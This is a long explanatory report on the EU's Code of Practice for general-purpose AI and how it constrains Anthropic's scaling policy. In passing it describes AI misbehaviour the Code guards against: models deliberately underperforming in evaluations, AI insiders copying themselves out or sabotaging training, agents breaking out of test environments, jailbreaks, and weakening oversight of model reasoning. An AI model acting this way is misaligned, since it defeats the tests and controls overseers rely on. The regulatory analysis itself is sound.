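# The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI as Outside Pressure on Anthropic's Scaling

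## What did Anthropic sign, and does the signature bind it?

Anthropic signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It places duties on "providers" of general-purpose AI models, meaning the companies that develop models able to perform a wide range of tasks and offer them under their own name. The Code sets out practical ways to meet those duties.

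Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's press release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The final text was due in May 2025 but came out on 10 July, after three drafts. The law firm Paul Weiss noted at the time that the drafters had considerably cut the part on large-scale risks and replaced many specific commitments with general principles.

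The Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter covers the policy on EU copyright law that the Act requires. Both concern every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies whose models are capable enough to fall under the Act's additional duties on large-scale risk, and it is the one that bears on Anthropic's scaling.

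### Models with systemic risk

The Act calls the most capable class "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces in its current form, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these elsewhere as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model also belongs if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

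Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the usual threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^23, a hundred times lower. The cumulative count towards 10^25 covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, including samples the developer later discards. It excludes compute for safety testing and for failed experiments whose results the developer discards.

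The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise as capabilities do, so a company that keeps building at the frontier should expect each new flagship model to fall into the class.

Article 52 also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that a model will meet it. Because companies allocate compute before a large training run starts, the Commission expects them to estimate the run's compute beforehand and to notify it then if the estimate meets the threshold. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method behind it.

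A provider can argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider must prove this, and the duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission does not accept safeguards, whether planned or already working, as grounds for taking a model out of the systemic-risk class. On its reading, a model with safeguards still poses the risk, and the safeguards count only towards the separate duty to reduce it. Strong safeguards would therefore not exempt a Claude model from these duties.

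Those duties stand in Article 55(1). The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines gives them in substance as follows:

- **Evaluation.** The provider tests the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and the provider must document it.
- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** The provider assesses and reduces possible systemic risks at the level of the EU, including risks that stem from the model's development as well as from its release or use.
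- **Incident reporting.** The provider tracks serious incidents and reports them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay.
- **Cybersecurity.** The provider protects the model and its physical infrastructure adequately, for instance against theft.

The second duty matters most for a developer whose safeguards lag behind its model's capabilities, and it is also the least precise. The provider must "assess and mitigate" risks, but the duty specifies no number and lists no capabilities at which development has to stop. The Commission's guidelines add that measures should be effective, adequate and proportionate to the risks, but don't specify how much mitigation is enough. The Safety and Security chapter exists largely to provide a procedure for deciding that.

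The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. Only the Commission can enforce these duties, so Anthropic faces one supervisor here instead of 27 national ones. The AI Office has promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" and encourages providers to contact it informally while they are still training a model. It also expects providers of models with systemic risk to report to it without being asked, whether or not they have signed the Code.

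### Anthropic's statement of July 2025

On 21 July 2025, eleven days after the Code came out, Anthropic announced that it "intends to sign". The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists the company as a signatory with no exceptions, so it has taken on all three chapters, including Safety and Security.

Much of the announcement concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards the company's models need as they become more capable. An unmet safeguard is one that the RSP or the Code calls for, given a model's measured capabilities, but that is not yet in place.

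Anthropic presents the Code as an extension of its existing practices, describing the Code's "mandatory Safety and Security Frameworks" as building upon the RSP. In such a framework, a signatory tells the AI Office how it will assess, accept and reduce systemic risks. The frameworks are mandatory only for companies that have chosen to sign the Code. Anthropic singles out the assessment of catastrophic risks, particularly those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

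Anthropic then argues for flexibility. It had revised the RSP several times in the nearly two years since first publishing it. It cites an update that clarified which attackers its ASL-3 Security Standard, one of the policy's tiers of protection, must withstand. It says the industry is still working out how to assess the risks named in the Code, and that bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, should help set common practice. Anthropic also makes its praise conditional, saying the Act and the Code will help Europe "if thoughtfully implemented".

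Anthropic's statement supports the Code but commits the company to little. Anthropic does not promise to withhold a model that lacks a required safeguard, and it does not address what would happen if a later version of the RSP required less than the Code. The passage on flexibility suggests, if anything, that Anthropic wants to keep the right to rewrite its own rules. Any force the signature has must therefore come from the law around it.

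### The duty and the means of proof

There are two layers of obligation. The first is Article 55, which binds every provider that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Placing a model on the market means first making it available there in the course of business. Anthropic would owe all four of the article's duties for such a model even if it had never signed anything.

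The Code is the second layer. Under Articles 55(2) and 56, a provider can use it as one way to show that it has met the first. Paul Weiss concluded that the Code creates no legally binding obligations, citing its stated purpose of helping providers meet existing duties "without creating new ones". But the firm also advised companies to weigh the risk of publicly accepting commitments that may go beyond the text of the Act. The two remarks are compatible, because a commitment with no legal force of its own can still give a regulator something far more concrete to check than "assess and mitigate".

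Skipping a measure in the Safety and Security chapter would weaken Anthropic's proof of compliance on that point, but would not be an offence in itself. Anthropic would then have to show by other adequate means that it had satisfied Article 55(1). If it failed to do so, it would be in breach of Article 55, and any fine would be imposed under the Act.

In its *General FAQ* on signing the Code, the European Commission asks for the signature of someone with enough authority to bind the provider, such as a senior executive. It also confirms that a signatory may withdraw at any time, and mentions no notice period or penalty. Because Anthropic can revoke it at will, the signature is weak as a promise. Its effect is to change what the Commission looks at while Anthropic remains a signatory.

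### Why the Code gives no presumption of conformity

Providers could use the Code to prove compliance only after an official assessment. Under Article 56(6), the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether a code of practice is adequate. The Commission published its opinion on 1 August 2025, according to the CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and found that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, noted that the Board would make its own assessment and that the Code would still be monitored and might be adapted. The Board has since agreed with the Commission.

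The finding means that following the Code is an acceptable way for a company to show compliance. It does not cover whether Anthropic or any other signatory follows the Code.

Summaries of the Code often go further and describe signatories as having a "presumption of conformity". In EU product law, this means that a company that follows a harmonised standard (a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request) is presumed to comply with the law, and an authority that disagrees has to rebut that presumption.

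The Act distinguishes relying on a code of practice from having a presumption of conformity, and the summaries are wrong to equate them. The European Commission's *Article 53* page reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments. Under Article 53(4), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Compliance with harmonised standards gives a presumption of conformity, but only for the duties those standards cover. Article 53 concerns the duties of all general-purpose providers, but the Commission cites Article 55(2) for the same rule on systemic risk. The Commission also states in its guidelines that standards grant the presumption, "as opposed to adherence to a code of practice".

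The difference may matter less in practice than the legal wording suggests, at least while relations are good. Paul Weiss reported that the AI Office had committed to treating signatories that comply with the Code as complying with the corresponding duties in the Act, and the firm raised the possibility of a "safe harbour". But this is a statement of intent, which the AI Office could revise. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers either, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

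The difference would matter most in a dispute over an unmet safeguard. If Anthropic had a presumption of conformity, it could point to the standard and leave the AI Office to prove a breach. Because signing the Code does not show that any particular model complies, Anthropic has to present evidence that it did what the commitments require, and the Commission can find that evidence insufficient.

The Commission can also approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure that puts a law into effect. This would give the code "general validity" within the EU. The Commission explains in its FAQ on a different code, the one for labelling AI-generated content, that this step is separate from the adequacy assessment. It does not appear to have taken this step for the general-purpose Code. On its page about that Code, the Commission reports the two adequacy assessments, mentions no implementing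 act, and still calls the Code a voluntary tool. This is not conclusive, but the Commission would be unlikely to omit an act that applies across the EU.

It is also unclear what general validity would change for a company that had not signed, since the Commission's guidelines use the phrase without explaining it. Article 53(4) of the Act requires alternative proof from providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code, whereas the guidelines refer throughout to a code "assessed as adequate". A strict reader could take "approved" to mean approved by implementing act, in which case the present Code would not qualify. The Commission clearly does not read it that way, and a signatory has no reason to raise the point.

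### What signing brings and what leaving would cost

The advantages of signing are mostly procedural. The European Commission commits to focusing its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, so they have a fairly good idea of what the AI Office will ask about. The Commission also mentions "increased trust". It says providers outside the Code may receive more requests for information (demands for documents or answers under Article 91) and for access to test their models, because the AI Office would know less about how they comply and would need more detail.

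Signing can also help when the Commission sets a fine. Depending on the circumstances, the Commission may treat commitments that a provider has implemented under the Code as a mitigating factor. If Anthropic were fined over a missing safeguard, it probably would not have implemented the commitment covering that safeguard, so that commitment would be unlikely to reduce the fine. Its record on the other commitments might still count in its favour.

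Signing also brought a first-year advantage that has now expired. The AI Office offered to work closely with signatories so they could release models in the EU without delay, and it agreed to treat those that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission expects full compliance with the Act's duties.

If Anthropic withdrew, it would lose these advantages but still have all four duties. It would have to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests doing this through a gap analysis, which would still compare Anthropic's measures with those in the Code. Anthropic would presumably also lose its place in the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories discuss how to apply the Code in meetings chaired by the AI Office.

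Unlike Anthropic, Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories, and PPC Land, a trade news site, reported in July 2025 that it would not sign. Meta still owes the Article 55 duties for any model with systemic risk that it places on the EU market, and it has to prove compliance by its own means. The Commission had no power to fine Meta for breaching those duties in the first year, so that year gives little evidence of the consequences of staying outside the code now.

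xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a middle course and signed only the Safety and Security chapter. On systemic risk it stands where Anthropic stands. On transparency and copyright, the European Commission notes, it must demonstrate compliance by alternative means. The benefits of the Code thus come chapter by chapter, and a provider that opts out of one chapter loses them for that chapter only. Nothing in the published terms would seem to prevent Anthropic from doing the reverse of xAI, keeping the chapters on transparency and copyright and dropping the one on safety. That would be a very visible choice, though, and it would invite questions about exactly the risks that the chapter covers.

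The Code may also change. The AI Office plans to review it at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any updated version, so Anthropic would have to decide again whether to sign a stricter one.

The case for remaining a signatory is fairly strong as long as Anthropic's practice is close to the Code anyway, because signing then requires little extra work and saves paperwork. The case weakens if Anthropic's practice diverges from the Code, because the Commission's focus on adherence would draw attention to each difference. Even so, withdrawing would change only how Anthropic has to argue that it complies, since the duty to mitigate systemic risk would still apply.

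### When the duties apply

The duties took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. In 2026, further legislation called the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems but kept the August 2026 enforcement date for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor.

Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply. The European Commission counts everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, including versions produced after release, and applies the longer deadline to such models throughout their life. A newer version of Claude might therefore qualify for the extra time if it came from the same pre-training run as a version that Anthropic had placed on the EU market before the cut-off, but a model from a new run would not.

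- **2 August 2025:** The duties begin to apply to newly released models. Providers that are already training or planning a model with systemic risk have two weeks to notify the Commission.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gains the power to enforce the duties, including by demanding information, ordering measures and imposing fines.
- **2 August 2027:** Providers must have brought models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

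## What must a signatory show before it may go on with a model?

A signatory must show that the model's systemic risks are acceptable under its own written criteria. If it cannot, it has to hold the model back, improve the safeguards and assess the risks again.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out this procedure in the ten commitments of its Safety and Security chapter. The first six run from writing a framework to securing the model. The other four cover reports to the AI Office, internal responsibility, incidents and records. The nine chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it, according to a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

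### The framework

Under Commitment 1, a signatory adopts a "state-of-the-art" Safety and Security Framework. Among other things, it must contain:

- the criteria by which the provider will judge whether a risk is acceptable, with its reasons for choosing them;
- a high-level description of the safeguards the provider would need at each systemic risk tier;
- estimates of when the provider expects to have a model above the highest tier that its models have reached so far;
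- an account of whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go on with a model.

The provider must confirm the framework within four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market. Because the Commission expects notice before a large training run begins, the framework should normally exist while the model is still in training. To confirm it, the provider only has to complete its own internal approvals. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days, but the Code includes no step at which the Office approves or rejects the framework.

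After release, the provider must review the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or is no longer being followed. The review must cover any departures from the framework and the reasons for them. If more departures are likely, the provider must also plan how to correct the problem. It can rewrite the framework at any time if it records how and why in a changelog.

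The provider runs lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points it chooses, such as a given amount of training compute or a new stage of development. It must carry out a full assessment before placing the model on the market, and repeat it if something materially undermines its reasons for calling the risks acceptable. For its most capable models, it must also repeat the assessment every six months in most cases. The Code sets no date for a full assessment during training, but a worrying result in a lighter test can lead to one.

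### Identifying and analysing the risks

Commitment 2 requires every signatory to examine four risks, however unlikely it thinks they are. The definitions are in the chapter's appendices, which one of the vice-chairs, Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces on an unofficial website:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons much easier to design or acquire.
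- **Loss of control:** humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios of how the risk could lead to harm.

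Under Commitment 3, the provider then analyses each risk. It gathers background information, tests the model, works out how the model could cause harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate" or "critical".

When testing a model, evaluators must use at least state-of-the-art "elicitation", meaning technical work to bring out everything the model can do. They must match the skill of the attackers in the provider's own scenarios and guard against the model deliberately underperforming during tests. The appendices give 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests.

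Besides the provider's own staff, qualified outside evaluators must test the model, and they must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. A provider may skip this outside testing in two cases. The first is when it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when the model is no more capable or risky than one it has already shown to be safe. A company scaling up its models will seldom be able to use the second exemption for a new flagship, which is usually meant to be more capable than the last.

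### How a provider decides what is acceptable

Under Commitment 4, the provider decides, based on its findings, whether it may go on with a model. It also sets all the criteria for that decision, which Measure 4.1 covers.

For each of the four named risks, the provider must define measurable tiers of systemic risk. It defines them by what the model can do, and may add other measures, such as what the model tends to do or how likely harm is. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. For other systemic risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

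The Code sets no threshold and no tolerable probability of harm. It requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, but sets no minimum number beyond that. Read literally, a single unreached tier for each risk might be enough, although the provider would have to defend that choice as "appropriate".

A risk can reach a tier and still be acceptable, because the provider can consider the effect of the safeguards that its framework describes for that tier. The provider must explain how it uses the tiers to reach a decision and justify how this ensures that each risk is acceptable. It must do the same for the overall risk, because several risks that are acceptable individually may not be acceptable together. The Code does not prescribe how to add them up.

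The provider must also build in a safety margin. According to the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance when it gains new tools.
- The tests may have missed some of its abilities, or similar tests may have proved inaccurate in the past.
- Someone may get round the safeguards or switch them off, or the model itself may undermine them.

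Suppose a provider sets a tier at a 50% success rate on a set of difficult hacking tasks, and its earlier tests typically underestimated success rates by ten percentage points. The provider would struggle to justify treating a score of 45% as safely below the tier. But the margin only has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk", so the provider again decides its size.

### What the provider must do if the risks are not acceptable

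Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable.

The rule covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it, though Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET (2025), describes it as a condition for release. The glossary defines use as use "by the Signatory or other actors", which would include a company's own staff working with an unreleased model. The Act itself may not reach that far. The European Commission maintains that the Code stays within the Act's scope, but a provider could argue that it has promised more on this point than the law demands.

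The words "and/or" do not settle whether the provider may judge the three activities separately. On one plausible reading it may, so it could find that further training in a secure facility is acceptable while public release is not. On a stricter reading, an unacceptable risk would stop all three. Even on the looser reading, the provider needs a favourable determination for whichever activity it continues.

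The provider must act if the risks are unacceptable, and also if it can reasonably foresee that they soon will be. Before proceeding, it has to take appropriate measures to ensure that the risks "are and will remain acceptable". In particular, it must:

- withhold the model from the market, restrict access, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary";
- put safety or security mitigations in place;
- identify and analyse the risks again, and make a new acceptance determination.

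This list does not mention pausing training. The general rule implies a pause, since a provider may not continue development until it has found the risks acceptable, but the only specific restrictions concern the market. A provider that wanted to keep training would probably try to use that omission first.

Measure 4.2 sets no time limit on the process and makes no exception for a provider whose competitors have already released similar models. A provider could try to write such an exception into its acceptance criteria under Measure 4.1, but it would then have to justify how the exception keeps the risk acceptable. That is hard to do if its only argument is that a competitor is taking the same risk.

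### Safety and security mitigations

Commitment 5 requires appropriate safeguards against harmful behaviour or misuse, which includes making them "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Attackers may try to get round a model's restrictions with specially designed prompts (jailbreaking) or remove them through further training (fine-tuning). The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages, starting with vetted users.

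The provider must also test whether these safeguards work. The more its finding that the risk is acceptable depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test it. It must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got round it, and how likely it is to become less effective.

Commitment 6 concerns the theft or unauthorised release of the model. The provider sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include at least insiders and non-state groups. Zacherl reproduces the definition of a non-state group: roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Insiders include AI models that might copy themselves out or sabotage training. The provider must also guard against "other expected threat actors", a phrase that does not expressly mention states. Hostile states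 are an obvious candidate for a leading AI developer, but the provider makes the initial decision on whether to include them.

The Code of Practice lists specific security controls, including encryption, multi-factor authentication, a register of everywhere copies of the model are stored, and limits on who can access it. A provider can replace a listed control with one that serves the same purpose, and can introduce controls in stages as the model becomes more capable. The security duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

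The security commitment thus specifies more in advance than the safety commitment. The AI Office can compare a provider's security controls with a list, but for safety it has examples and a general standard of robustness.

### An example: a cyber safeguard fails its test

Suppose a provider's framework has a cyber-offence tier for models that can attack a well-defended company network from start to finish without human help. At that tier, the framework requires a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks and that skilled testers cannot get round within a set number of hours. The provider's evaluations show that a new model has reached the tier, and the testers get round the filter in an afternoon.

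The provider then has to take the following steps:

1. It treats the model as having reached the tier. It may repeat a faulty test, but it must use methods that minimise the risk of underestimating the model. If the score is close to the line, the safety margin counts against the provider.
2. It takes the filter's failure into account. It cannot assess the risk as if the filter worked as designed.
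3. It makes the acceptance determination. Its own framework calls for a working filter at this tier, so the risk is not acceptable unless other safeguards make up for the failure.
4. It does not release the model as planned. It can withhold the model or restrict access to it. If the filter had failed only after release, the provider would also have to consider withdrawing or recalling the model.
5. It repairs the filter or adds other safeguards, then repeats the assessment. It can reuse any earlier work that is still valid.
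6. It goes ahead only if the new determination is favourable. It then has to explain its reasons to the AI Office in the Model Report.

The procedure is fairly strict for a provider that applies its framework as written, but the provider can still exercise judgement at several points.

The provider may have some choice of safeguard. Its framework needs only a "high-level description" of what each tier requires, so a vaguely worded framework might allow account monitoring instead of a filter. This could be sensible if monitoring works better, but the provider would still have to test it and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

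Restricted release raises a similar problem. Giving the model to only a few vetted security companies could greatly reduce the risk, and the Code suggests staged access as one safeguard. But it sets no maximum number of customers and no minimum standard for vetting them. The provider's argument that it has restricted access weakens as the group grows, and the Code doesn't specify when that argument fails.

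The provider could also continue to train the model or use it internally. It might argue that the filter protects against misuse by outside customers, who have no access yet. That argument is reasonable for misuse by customers, but it does not cover theft, misuse by staff or an agent that breaks out of its test environment. The provider would have to assess those risks before relying on the argument.

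The most worrying option is to change the framework. The provider could raise the capability level that defines the tier, or lower the pass mark for the filter, and then find the risk acceptable. The rules on updates do not expressly forbid this after a failed test. The provider may even have a good reason for it, such as new evidence that the test was unrealistic. It would have to record how and why it made the change and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The framework would also have to remain state-of-the-art. A change made only to get the model through would be hard to defend, because signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. But the provider does not need the AI Office's consent, so the Office could object only after the change was made.

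### The criticism that providers set their own criteria

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that this freedom is the system's central weakness, and that the AI Office is enforcing "against definitions it has little power over". The paper notes that although the Code requires providers to justify their acceptance criteria, they also have discretion over how much justification to give and what counts as adequate.

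She does not think that more testing will solve the problem, because some choices about safety are not technical. Her examples come from recent decisions by AI companies:

- When OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted refusals to carry out dangerous tasks as successes. This means it preferred to overestimate the model's abilities rather than miss one.
- OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, and deployed the model anyway. It treated the model's underlying alignment, its tendency to behave as intended, as the main safeguard.
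- Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Days later, its chief executive committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators.

Martino Lena thinks all of these decisions may be defensible, but she objects that no regulator required the companies to disclose or explain them as value judgements. She proposes that the AI Office publish a taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which providers make these judgements. Providers would have to state their choice at each point, and the AI Office could compare their answers. She does not want the Office to set fixed safety thresholds, because she thinks the technology changes too fast.

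One of the Code's answers to this criticism is its requirement to use the state of the art. The glossary that Zacherl reproduces defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as best, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. Providers therefore cannot meet the higher standard by agreeing among themselves on something weaker. The requirement applies to the framework as a whole, to evaluations, to how providers model and estimate risk, and to tests of safeguards.

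The state-of-the-art standard constrains the tiers less. Measure 4.1 requires only that they be "appropriate", which the glossary defines broadly enough to include ordinary best practice. The AI Office could reply that the tiers are part of the framework, which must be state-of-the-art, and that signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often" have to meet that standard. Even so, the state of the art is mainly a standard for methods. Research can show which of two tests better detects hacking ability, but not how much risk of a major cyber-attack a society should accept.

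The duty to give reasons also limits the provider's freedom. Besides justifying its criteria in the framework, the provider must explain in detail why a particular model's risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins, and state the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. It must also record why it chose a particular method. These documents would help the AI Office find inconsistencies, such as a provider reducing its safety margin just before a release. However, the reasoning can become circular, because the provider must justify how its criteria keep risk acceptable while using the same criteria to define "acceptable".

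Outside evaluators can find that a model is more capable than the provider thought, or that a safeguard does not work. But their task under the Code is to test the model, not to judge whether the tier is in the right place. The provider also selects them, although it must follow the rules on qualifications and independence. Martino Lena's example of Mythos 5.1 shows that a signatory could refuse the UK institute access and still comply by using someone else, because the Code requires qualified outside evaluation but does not name the institute as the evaluator.

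Her example of the refusals damages the Code less than she suggests. Signatories must minimise the risk of underestimating a model, so the drafters already preferred to avoid that error. Providers must also tell the AI Office how they scored their evaluations. Her point about monitoring is stronger. The Code treats reasoning that has become harder for humans to read as relevant information for the AI Office, but does not specify how much loss of oversight is too much.

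CSET's further defence is that providers choose the level of risk they accept but must do so in advance, so they "cannot adjust their level of tolerance flexibly" before a release. This is an advantage over deciding case by case under commercial pressure, but CSET overstates it. A provider can still update its framework after seeing its test results, though the Code requires it to leave a record of the change.

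That record is useful only if someone competent examines it. The drafters recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and the full team implementing the Act to 200. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier developments. The public can do little of this checking because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if and insofar as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, a limit that CSET criticises.

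The criticism therefore seems right about the acceptable level of risk but less convincing about the methods for measuring it. A provider must measure danger to a demanding standard, with outsiders involved, but has much more freedom to decide how much danger is acceptable. Martino Lena's taxonomy would make that decision easier to see but leave it with the provider. She wants the AI Office to introduce the taxonomy in the next revision of the Code, and the first regular review is due by July 2027.

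### How far the chapter exceeds industry practice

CSET concluded in July 2025 that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". It cited assessments that had found that most, if not all, AI developers managed risk inadequately. Almost none had defined what level of risk they would accept, and fewer than half of the companies in one review had reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Under the chapter, a signatory must define tiers for four risks, test for all of them and decide in advance how it will use the results.

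AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary published two days after the Code, similarly predicted that the chapter would push leading companies towards safer practices. Both assessments compare the new text with what companies did before it applied, so they are evidence of what the drafters asked for, not of what signatories have since done.

In August 2025, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released a template for a safety framework that draws mainly on the chapter. It includes sections on acceptance determinations and estimated timelines for reaching higher tiers, with sample wording and blanks for the provider to fill in. METR cautioned that the template might not fully adhere to the Code. A common format could make frameworks easier to compare, but providers would still have to supply their own tiers.

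CSET's finding also concerns the whole industry. Anthropic already had its RSP when it signed, so the chapter probably required less change from Anthropic than from a company that had never defined an unacceptable risk.

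## What does the Code add to Anthropic's own scaling policy?

The Code mainly adds a rule that Anthropic's own policy, the RSP, no longer contains. A signatory may not proceed with a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable and, on the better reading, this applies whatever its competitors do. The RSP had a similar rule when Anthropic signed the Code in July 2025, but Anthropic dropped it seven months later. The Code also covers risks that the RSP leaves out, and it lets a regulator see the company's decisions.

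### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The first RSP, published in September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when the company signed the Code, describes the RSP as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risks below acceptable levels. This is very close to Measure 4.2 of the Code, which is not surprising, since GovAI counts the AI Act among the laws built on company frameworks such as the RSP.

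*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al.), also from July 2025, compares companies' existing practices with the Code's third draft. It predates Anthropic's change of policy, so it is of historical interest only.

That change came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The company now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safeguards, and regular Risk Reports on its models, but it no longer promises to stop whenever its safeguards are inadequate.

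Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone.

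### What the policy now requires

The latest version appears to be Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July 2026. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July, so it may have revised the policy again by December.

In version 3.4 of its scaling policy, Anthropic promises to delay a model in two situations. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

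- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- **Competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety. It will then delay until its own efforts to reduce risk match or exceed theirs.

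These promises leave out what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. One promise would not apply because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead, and the rival's weak safeguards would release it from the other. Anthropic remains free to pause in cases the promises do not cover, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

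The promises to delay also leave out some unmet safeguards. Neither would apply to a model that could help people develop biological weapons but could not automate AI research. Anthropic does promise to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, including filters against misuse and controls on who can bypass them. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, it would extend protections of at least that strength to more uses. Its recommendation for the industry is more demanding and would probably require security at roughly "SL4", a level defined by the research organisation RAND, to keep out well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic does not promise to reach that level itself.

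The threshold for automated AI research has proved difficult to define. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI training by nine, a year at twice the rate would multiply it by about 81.

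In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met when overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools make progress much faster than it would be without them. It argued that such a trend might continue without accelerating. The distinction is reasonable, but Anthropic was narrowing a threshold it was approaching.

Four months later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which the company based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the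 filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

The announcement does not necessarily oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Anthropic's promise for when it is ahead covers models it "will imminently develop", which may now include its next one. But the promise applies only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and a company with several well-funded rivals will seldom have that evidence.

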